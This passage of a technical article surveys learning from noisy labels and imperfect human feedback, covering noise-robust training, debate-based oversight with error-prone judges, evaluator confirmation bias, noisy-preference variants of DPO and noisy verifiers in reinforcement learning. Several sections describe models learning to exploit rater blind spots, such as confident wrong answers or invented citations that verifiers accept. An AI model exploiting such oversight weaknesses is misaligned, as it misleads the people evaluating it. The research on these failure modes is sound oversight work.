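|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
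| DivideMix | 92.9% | 92.6% |

Forward correction assumes a single matrix, so it recovers little of the accuracy lost to human errors. DivideMix needs no matrix, because it picks out examples whose labels look wrong and treats them as unlabelled. The "worst" set also exaggerates the problem, because it collects the mistakes that any of three people made on confusing photographs. With one worker's labels, ordinary training scored 4.5 to 6 points lower on human errors than on artificial ones. On CIFAR-100 the gap was about 1 point, and forward correction did slightly better on human errors than on artificial ones.

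The linear classifier from Zhu and colleagues set its record on labels from CIFAR-N while ignoring the noise. Noise that depends on the example is therefore no great obstacle when the correct label is usually the most frequent one. This isn't always the case in CIFAR-100, where workers gave photographs of pine trees, shrews and streetcars some wrong label more often than the right one. Some other apparent errors are really ambiguities. For example, the original dataset labels a photograph of a man holding a flatfish "flatfish", while workers tended to label it "man".

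### Do the noise experiments apply to human raters?

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. They took correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each clean one, only about 11% of the labels were right, but a network still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels for each clean one, accuracy was above 85%.

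Learning from mostly random labels takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels, clean and random, therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. This is close to the factor of 21 that the inverse-square rule predicts when the true class's lead shrinks from 1/11 to 1/51.

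*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that some deep networks, given enough data, tolerate any symmetric error rate below (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which the true class stops being the most frequent label.

Some participants in online debates about AI safety have cited Rolnick and colleagues' results as evidence against a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

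1. Human raters make systematic errors, which have short descriptions and are easy to predict.
2. The best predictor of human ratings therefore predicts the errors as well.
3. A capable system that learns perfectly from ratings will learn this predictor, not what the raters were trying to judge.
4. If such a system then maximizes the ratings as far as it can, the result is fatal.

Neural networks can learn to recognize digits from data with twenty noisy labels for each correct one, so optimists ask why biased ratings should lead to disaster rather than slightly worse performance.

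Critics reply that the experiments leave out the kind of error Yudkowsky means. Rolnick and colleagues did test biased noise, in which one wrong label was more common than the others. But the error depended only on the class, and the most common wrong label was never more frequent than the correct one. By one critic's reading of the results, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50% when the two were equally frequent. Extrapolating from the same experiment, one would expect the network to learn the wrong label if it became more frequent than the correct one. Rolnick and colleagues claim robustness only while the correct label is at least slightly more frequent than any wrong one.

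A defender of the optimistic reading answered that labeling some ones "seven" is also a regular error with a short description. If networks learn such errors, accuracy should fall steadily as the errors become more common, but it hardly fell. The critic responded that accuracy is the wrong measure. A network trained on data where 20% of ones are labeled "seven" should learn to give "seven" a probability of about 20%. Its most probable label is still "one", so it scores as correct even though it has learned the error, until the wrong label becomes more common than the right one.

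The defender objected that if a change in the most common label were the whole explanation, accuracy would stay flat under uniform noise, where the correct label is always the most common. Instead, accuracy declined. Another participant suggested that the network had too little data to detect the correct label's small lead, and the experiments on dataset size support this. Limited data explains the gradual decline, and the change in the most common label explains the sudden drop. The critics therefore have the stronger argument. The experiments show that networks can find a weak signal among random errors, but they don't test what happens where the most common label is wrong.

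Whether a model learns a rater's errors also depends on what it can recognise. Suppose a rater passes the 20% of flawed answers that have invented citations, and these answers contain the same factual slips as other flawed answers. If a learner can detect the slips but not the invented citations, the rater's errors look random to it, and it correctly learns to fail all flawed answers. A more capable learner that can also detect invented citations will learn to pass the answers that contain them, as the rater does. Greater ability can therefore make a learner less accurate when it is trained only to match the labels.

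Language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting text, and training on ratings then adjusts them only slightly. Optimists also argue that this brief adjustment might bring out a concept of correctness the model already has, without teaching it the rater's blind spots. Critics answer that a model trained on so much human writing is better prepared to predict people's mistakes. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from theory alone which is stronger. Both sides also cite experiments in which strong models learn from weaker supervisors.

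An important question is how often raters misjudge more than half of the answers of some recognisable kind. They do so for a few classes in CIFAR-100, even though its images are simple photographs. A model's outputs can also push raters' error rate above one half. In one case, training on human feedback raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted from 41% to 65%. Yudkowsky's last step therefore needs a separate argument. A classifier that copies the careless rater is wrong about 10% of answers, but a system that searches for high ratings may produce many more answers of the kind that rater gets wrong.

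### Irving's oracle with a bounded share of errors

An oversight procedure might reach conclusions that don't depend on systematic errors in the labels, instead of removing those errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) works out how to do this in debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He treats the human as an *oracle* with random answers. For each question *x*, the oracle *H* draws an answer from a probability distribution *H*(*x*), much as a rater's record comes from a column of *T*(*x*).

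The theory of debate starts from a long procedure that would reach a safe conclusion if it could put every relevant question to the human. That would take far too many questions, so the debate examines only a few of the steps. Averaging enough answers can overcome random errors, but repeating a question doesn't help if the human is systematically wrong about it. The procedure then has to support its conclusion with different questions.

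Irving therefore assumes that the human is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, where the questions come from some distribution μ and nobody knows which ones are affected. In the debate, one system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving adds a rule for Bob:

1. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. The classifier may mark at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ.
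3. If the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for the statement that holds up under any such set of errors. Suppose Alice claims that a program never deletes users' files, and the only argument for this depends on the human's answer to a question about one subtle function. Bob can mark that question and reverse the answer, so Alice loses. To win, she would also need to support the claim through other questions that Bob can't mark at the same time.

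This assumption differs from a limit on the error rate for each example, because the human may be wrong every time on the affected questions, as the careless rater is. A learner that copied such labels would be wrong on up to a fraction ε of cases, whereas the debate is meant to avoid relying on any of those cases.

The human's error rate depends on μ, which could describe the questions people normally face or the ones that trained debaters end up asking. Debaters might steer towards questions that are rare in ordinary life, and the human could be wrong about nearly all of those while being wrong about less than 1% of ordinary questions. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that the human is usually right about them.

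Bob's classifier is also too large to present in a debate. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy whether it would mark each question. Sampling from μ then shows whether the copy marks too many questions. But the copy has to work out its strategy before it knows how the debate will go, which may be very hard. Irving is also unsure how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

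In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to check against. Irving gave two replies. Sometimes a larger team of experts with more time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with the ordinary ones gives an estimate of ε, provided μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admits this isn't a great option. This method gives the largest error rate the developers can tolerate, and the human's actual error rate may be higher.

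Dai also doubted that many important claims have arguments that survive such errors. Suppose the oracle reports whether programs eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could mark every one of them and stay below ε. Irving's reply doesn't address this objection, which seems serious for any specialised claim when μ covers a wide range of subjects. A narrower μ would require a new estimate of ε for each subject.

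Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more detailed theory. Tiredness tends to cause fairly random mistakes, while manipulation causes mistakes in a predictable direction, and a single number for human error doesn't distinguish between them.

### Evaluators who expect the model to be right

An evaluator's errors can also depend on what the evaluator believes about the model. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of them correctly.

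In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, multiplying the odds they gave it by about 2.2 on average, compared with about 4.5 when it was right.

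People who read both arguments deferred less and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study did not find that they improved significantly more. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, combined what it told them in a useful way, or both. Catching the model's errors would be harder if it were wrong but consistent.

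In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each. After reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4, participants spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online, without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

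| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then research | about half of 106 | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and list of questions, then research | about half of 106 | 73% |
| Research only | 10 | 73% |

The lists of suggested questions didn't help. One likely reason is the quality of the questions, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants in both main groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened with a later wave of participants who received an extra $15 for each correct answer.

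Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the design doesn't prove it. Websites may offer real support for a wrong answer that sounds right, which could mislead an unbiased reader too. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer were no more accurate on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%, and the group is too small to settle the question.

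For oversight, total accuracy matters less than where the errors fall. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would be right 75% of the time but catch none of its mistakes, and their labels would add no information to the model's own answers. Hiding the model's answer might reduce the bias, but Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can often guess what a model would claim, for example when judging whether it is telling the truth about its own intentions.

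The AAAI version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) restricts its negative results to the simple methods it tested, and says they provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. It also reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. Much of that advantage may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

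## Noisy preferences in training from human feedback

A comparison between two answers is a binary label, and reward models learn from it through the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If *r* is an answer's reward, the chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

*p* = σ( *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) ).

Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. To allow for mistakes, let the record show the opposite of the true preference with probability ε, the *flip rate*. The chance that the record favours *a* is then

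(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

If 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, a response that annotators prefer 90% of the time is recorded as preferred only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels learns a reward gap of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 between the two responses, instead of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2.

| True preference | True gap | Recorded preference | Fitted gap |
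|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 98.8% | 4.39 | 79.3% | 1.34 |

When 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, the better answer still wins more often, so the ranking is preserved, but the fitted reward gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink the most. However bad the worse answer is, the fitted gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The fitted gaps also no longer add up. If the true reward gap is 2.2 between *a* and *b* and 2.2 between *b* and *c*, then it is 4.4 between *a* and *c*. The noisy labels imply gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34 instead. No three rewards have those gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them.

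A recorded preference of 74% could reflect a true preference of 74% with no label noise, or a true preference of 90% with a fraction ε = 20% of the labels flipped. Pairs with an unmistakable winner can serve as anchor points for estimating ε. If raters pick that winner only 80% of the time, ε is 20%.

### Direct preference optimisation and two opposite adjustments

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: a high expected reward, minus a penalty β for moving away from a frozen reference copy of the model. The model π that best meets this goal gives answer *y* to prompt *x* the probability

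π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*)/β ) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Both answers in a pair share the same *Z*, so it cancels from the gap between the recorded winner *y*_w and loser *y*_l:

*m* = β [ log( π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_w|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_l|*x*) ) ].

The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(*m*), so flipped labels affect the language model directly. With β = 0.5, a 90% preference should multiply the odds of the better answer against the worse one by 81. If 20% of the records are flipped, the target factor falls to 8.

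Flips at a single known rate have a symmetric mixing matrix, with 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε elsewhere, so the corrected loss follows from its inverse. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call the result robust DPO, or rDPO:

[ (1 − ε)(−log σ(*m*)) − ε(−log σ(−*m*)) ] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the recorded direction gets a weight of 1.33 and the reverse direction −0.33. An older remedy, *label smoothing*, also puts some weight on the reverse direction, but with a plus sign:

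(1 − ε)(−log σ(*m*)) + ε(−log σ(−*m*)).

Eric Mitchell proposed this version in 2023 as conservative DPO, or cDPO. Because −log σ(−*m*) equals −log σ(*m*) + *m*, both losses equal the plain DPO loss plus a multiple of *m*. Robust DPO subtracts ε*m*/(1 − 2ε), which pushes the gap *m* up, while cDPO adds ε*m*, which pushes it down.

The next table shows what a model learns under each loss when the true preference is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped. It includes forward correction, which applies the loss to the predicted probability of the recorded label, (1 − ε)σ(*m*) + εσ(−*m*), instead of the predicted preference, σ(*m*).

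| Loss | Fitted preference, many similar pairs | Fitted gap | Gap if the model memorizes one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74% | 1.05 | unlimited |
| Label smoothing | 64% | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | 2.20 | unlimited |
| Forward correction | 90% | 2.20 | unlimited |

On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the records, which adds to the noise the rater already introduced. But it limits how far one wrong record can move a model that fits each pair separately. Robust DPO's loss is correct on average but has no such limit, and it keeps falling as *m* grows.

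Chowdhury and colleagues prove that when a fraction ε of the preference labels are flipped, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as plain DPO on clean labels. That is 2.8 times as much at 20% flips and 25 times as much at 40%. The proof covers models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and it assumes the reference model produces varied enough answers. They also trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the pairs at random. The average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO. Plain DPO on clean labels also achieved 0.99.

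### Letting the flip rate vary by pair

Correcting for noise with a single flip rate gives wrong results when some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose the true preference is always 90%, but raters flip 40% of comparisons between long answers and 5% of those between short ones. The recorded preference is then 58% for the long answers and 86% for the short ones. Correcting both with the average flip rate of 22.5% gives 65% for the long answers and 115% for the short ones. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, robust DPO would keep widening the gap between the short answers without limit, even with unlimited data.

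*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip rate for each pair and uses it in the forward correction. A logistic regression estimates the rate from the lengths of the two answers, the model's probabilities for them, and the gap *m*. If a pair's estimated rate exceeds 50%, training pushes the model towards the answer recorded as worse. With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way picked the better answer in 78.9% of test pairs, compared with 65.0% for plain DPO and 64.0% for robust DPO.

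The simulation favours the method, though, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with another logistic model on features of the same kind, flipping every pair that scored above a threshold. They did make the task harder by giving the estimator only the lengths. Real errors may depend on properties that no one thought to include as features.

*Reliability-weighted DPO* needs no list of features. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and set the probability of its record at

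*wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*),

so 1 − *w* is the pair's own flip rate. With a free weight for every record, the weights could explain away any labels. A penalty therefore holds *w* at exactly 1 unless the model's own prediction strongly contradicts the record. At *w* = ½ the pair has no influence, and below ½ it counts in reverse. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use a fixed formula instead. It compares a pair's *m* with the running average and divides the pair's weight among three states: clean, flipped and tied.

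Luo and colleagues tested both methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, after flipping some labels at random. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored each trained model's answers above those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, with ties counting as half. The researchers gave robust DPO and smoothing the true flip rate.

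| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The methods in the last two rows appear almost unaffected by flips, and finding the wrong labels explains only part of this. Reliability weighting flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs and did just as well, though in their own test Cho and colleagues found that it distinguished them better, with an average "flipped" weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Both methods also beat plain DPO on data with no added flips. Either the original labels contain errors,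 or these losses help for some other reason, perhaps by keeping the model from fitting each record too closely.

One label per pair gives limited information about which labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true rewards, and gave each label a 50% prior chance of being flipped, would have a probability of 1/(1 + e^gap) of misjudging whether it was, where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers. This probability is 10% for a gap of 2.2 and close to 50% for near-equal answers. Finding every flip among *n* pairs requires gaps of at least about log *n*, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

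The simulations with a known true preference are more worrying for oversight. They represent a preference as a direction in a space of features and a strength. When labels were flipped at random, reliability weighting reduced the total error from 0.63 to 0.38 but hardly changed the error in direction (0.383 for plain DPO, 0.378 with weights), so it mainly restored the strength that the flips had removed. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the directional error rose to 0.591 for plain DPO and 0.566 with weights, compared with 0.153 for correct labels. The method starts from a model trained on the faulty records, which has already learned much of the bias.

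All the flips in these experiments are artificial, so the experiments show what happens if raters err at random or by a simple rule. They don't show whether real raters err in these ways.

### Confident answers and real raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested one suspected bias on real crowdworkers. They instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked the workers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check. The researchers also carefully checked a subset themselves. This table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error.

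| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each style, so the difference they found between default and assertive answers could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims, which partly explains why they contained fewer errors. A separate group of workers rated assertiveness, and their ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because good answers may sound more assertive.

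Rater bias toward confident answers affects training differently from random label flips. Suppose the reward for an accurate, cautious answer should be 1 higher than for a confident wrong one, but raters unknowingly add 2 to the reward of any answer that sounds confident. The wrong answer then wins 73% of the comparisons. A model that can recognise tone will match these win rates perfectly by learning the same bonus. The comparisons that contradict its predictions are the 27% in which the rater chose correctly, so a method that reverses strongly contradicted labels would reverse correct ones, if it reversed any. Training on these comparisons would also teach the model to sound surer than it should.

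### Experts with different standards

Hiring experts may reduce this bias, but experts can disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers by four language models to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they attended a 90-minute session where they went over the scales and did some practice ratings.

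They still agreed poorly. The *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 count as poor. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was −0.203 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". They disagreed more on answers about suicidal thoughts than on those about attention disorders.

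Much of the disagreement about boundaries came from one psychiatrist, Rater C, who gave 92% of all answers a 2. The negative alpha can arise when raters differ in strictness and one of them barely distinguishes between answers. It doesn't have to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A scored 4, hardly more than the 92% overall.

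The interviews explain the difference better than the coefficients do. Rater C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, and neither psychiatrist misread the answers. Three people are too few to tell how common each view is, but enough to show that raters given the same instructions can still apply different standards.

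Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them would remove some of this disagreement. If one psychiatrist is always a point stricter than another, both still prefer the same answer in every pair. But if one wants an explicit disclaimer and the other finds it cold, they will choose different answers. Averaging cancels independent errors around the same true value, but these two psychiatrists have different standards, so there is no shared value for the average to approach.

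For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm answer without a disclaimer, 40% prefer a colder one with it, and each group follows its own standard 95% of the time. The warm answer wins 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of comparisons. It would also win 59% if all raters shared one standard that favoured it 95% of the time and 40% of their labels were flipped. If a company applies robust DPO with ε = 40%, it will train the model as though 95% of raters preferred the warm answer, and treat the minority's considered judgement as a mistake. If the split were reversed, the same procedure would produce a 95% preference for the answer with the disclaimer.

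Showing each rater some pairs twice can distinguish the two cases, just as it separates habit from occasional noise in ratings. The company can then choose one standard or train a separate reward model for each.

### Ties and "cannot tell"

Most comparison data come from raters who had to choose one of two answers. When a rater can't decide, the accurate label is the candidate set "first is better or second is better". This set contains both options, so it carries no information about which answer is better. Its loss as a superset label is −log(*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0, where *p* is the model's probability that the first answer is better, and the pair has no effect on training.

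As with ratings, recording the set is better than forcing a guess. If a rater can't decide on 40% of comparisons and tosses a coin, half of those guesses are wrong, so the flip rate is 20% and the 90% preference becomes 74% again. With a "cannot tell" button, the remaining 60% of records show the correct 90%, and nobody has to estimate ε. Matching the precision of clean labels takes 1.7 times as many comparisons with the button and 5.9 times as many without it, even if ε is known. This assumes that the rater is equally likely to be undecided whichever answer is better.

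But treating every tie as an empty record can waste information, because raters declare ties more often when two answers are close. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds two older statistical models of ties into DPO. In one, the *Rao–Kupper model*, a rater declares a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.1, answers with equal rewards tie half the time. When the rewards differ by 2.2, the better answer wins 75% of comparisons, ties 21% and loses 4%. Training on a tie pulls the two answers' rewards together.

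If the Rao–Kupper model is right, discarding ties exaggerates the difference between answers. Wins then outnumber losses by 21 to 1, which suggests a gap of 3.0 instead of 2.2. Davidson's model keeps the ratio of wins to losses at e^gap, so discarding ties doesn't distort the estimated gap. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias in measured preference strength that a model without ties can cause, and proposes a way to reduce it.

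In tests on translation and summarization, adding near-equal pairs to the training data for plain DPO, with a winner forced on each, made the results worse. This gives developers a good reason to discard such pairs, as Llama 3's developers did. Chen and colleagues found that the tie-aware versions of DPO could use the same pairs, marked as ties, without this loss, and that including them kept the trained model closer to its reference copy. This shows that ties are safe to keep, but not that they improve the answers.

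Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate against plain DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% added. But on the ordinary data, removing the tied state from a smaller model lowered its average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%. They also compared a trained model with human votes in the MultiPref dataset. The average weight on "tied" was 0.081 for pairs on which people agreed, 0.090 where they were split and 0.100 where most voted for a tie. The weights are in the expected order, but the differences are too small to identify individual ties.

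Neither team trained on ties that people had declared. Chen and colleagues selected their ties by automatic quality scores or by a trained model's reward gaps. The answers in such a tie are about equally good by some measure, whereas a rater who answers "cannot tell" may only lack the expertise to judge. If a rater can't follow either of two proofs, one may be sound and the other worthless, and training toward similar rewards for them would be a mistake. A form with separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot tell" would let developers train on the ties and send the "cannot tell" pairs to someone who can judge them.

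## Imperfect rewards that the learner can exploit

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that the verifier labels, so even a fixed verifier's error rates can change during training.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and every wrong answer that cites an invented paper, but rejects all other wrong answers. At first, 50% of the model's answers are correct, 1% are wrong with an invented citation and 49% are wrong in some other way, so the verifier accepts only 1 in 50 wrong answers. In the simplest case, training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor until only accepted answers are left. The model is then correct 98% of the time, and the verifier accepts all of its remaining wrong answers. On harder questions, where correct answers and wrong answers with invented citations each start at 1%, the same process leaves half of the answers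 wrong.

### The Youden index and three regimes

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers rejected. They fill the mixing matrix:

| Verdict | True: correct | True: wrong |
|---|---|---|
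| accept | 1 − FNR | FPR |
| reject | FNR | 1 − FPR |

The determinant of this matrix is (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR) − FPR · FNR, which simplifies to

J = 1 − FNR − FPR.

This is the Youden index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The two-button rater, who passes 30% of flawed answers and flags 10% of correct ones, has a J of 0.6. With two classes, α(*T*) is the absolute value of J. The sign of J matters here because a verifier with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

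A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them is J instead of 1. The usual training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, that average is (1 − *p*)(1 − FNR) + *p* · FPR. Subtracting it gives correct answers an average *advantage* of *p*J and wrong ones −(1 − *p*)J. A perfect verifier would give *p* and −(1 − *p*), so noise multiplies both advantages by J. If half of the answers are wrong, the two-button rater gives advantages of +0.3 and −0.3 instead of +0.5 and −0.5.

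GRPO then divides the advantages by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for how the share of wrong answers changes during training. In its simplest form it is

d*p*/d*t* = −η · (J/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, *p* falls towards zero and the model learns. If J is zero, the model drifts. If J is negative, *p* rises towards 1 and accuracy collapses. In this theory, noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

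The prediction has two exceptions. First, if a model never produces a correct answer, training has no correct answers to reinforce, so *p* stays at 1. Second, developers often penalize the model for moving away from a reference copy. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J moves that point closer to the reference copy, so noise lowers the final accuracy too.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs while randomly flipping the verdicts of a test-based verifier. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on its first attempt.

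| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy follows J and collapses where the theory predicts. But accuracy differs between the two rows with a J of 0.3, where false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues attribute this to the late stages of training, but their formulas predict that false negatives do more damage there, because errors shrink as 1/*t*² without false negatives and only as 1/*t* with them.

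The division by σ is a better explanation. When the model solves a problem 13% of the time, and there are 70% false negatives and no false positives, very few answers earn a reward, so σ is small and dividing by it makes the update from each reward large. According to the equation, the model initially learns about 2.3 times as fast as it does with 70% false positives.

### How much random noise training survives

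Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on a random 40% of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. This gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, where J is zero.

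Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. They also rewarded Qwen for using any of 40 stock phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the model's reasoning grew too long to reach an answer. If such a crude reward works almost as well as a correct one, training is mostly bringing out abilities the model already has, and a weak signal may be enough to do that.

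Some of those abilities may come from having memorized the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the model in these tests, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, random or incorrect rewards gave the Qwen model little or no improvement, while correct rewards helped a lot. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn something new from rewards that are 40% wrong.

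How the errors are spread also matters. In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2. Lv and colleagues had expected random flips of individual answers to do less harm than reversing whole questions. One likely reason for the result is that many groups contain only correct or only wrong answers. Reversing every verdict in such a group leaves its rewards equal, so the group still gives GRPO no training signal. Flipping a single verdict makes the rewards differ, and GRPO then trains on the error.

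It is also unclear whether more computing power makes up for the noise. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 training steps, too early to observe where accuracy would settle. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a more direct test, using two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The gap in accuracy between noisy and clean rewards persisted even when the models wrote many more answers per question. "Rate, not fate" thus describes the direction of learning well, but it has not held up as a prediction of final accuracy.

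### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

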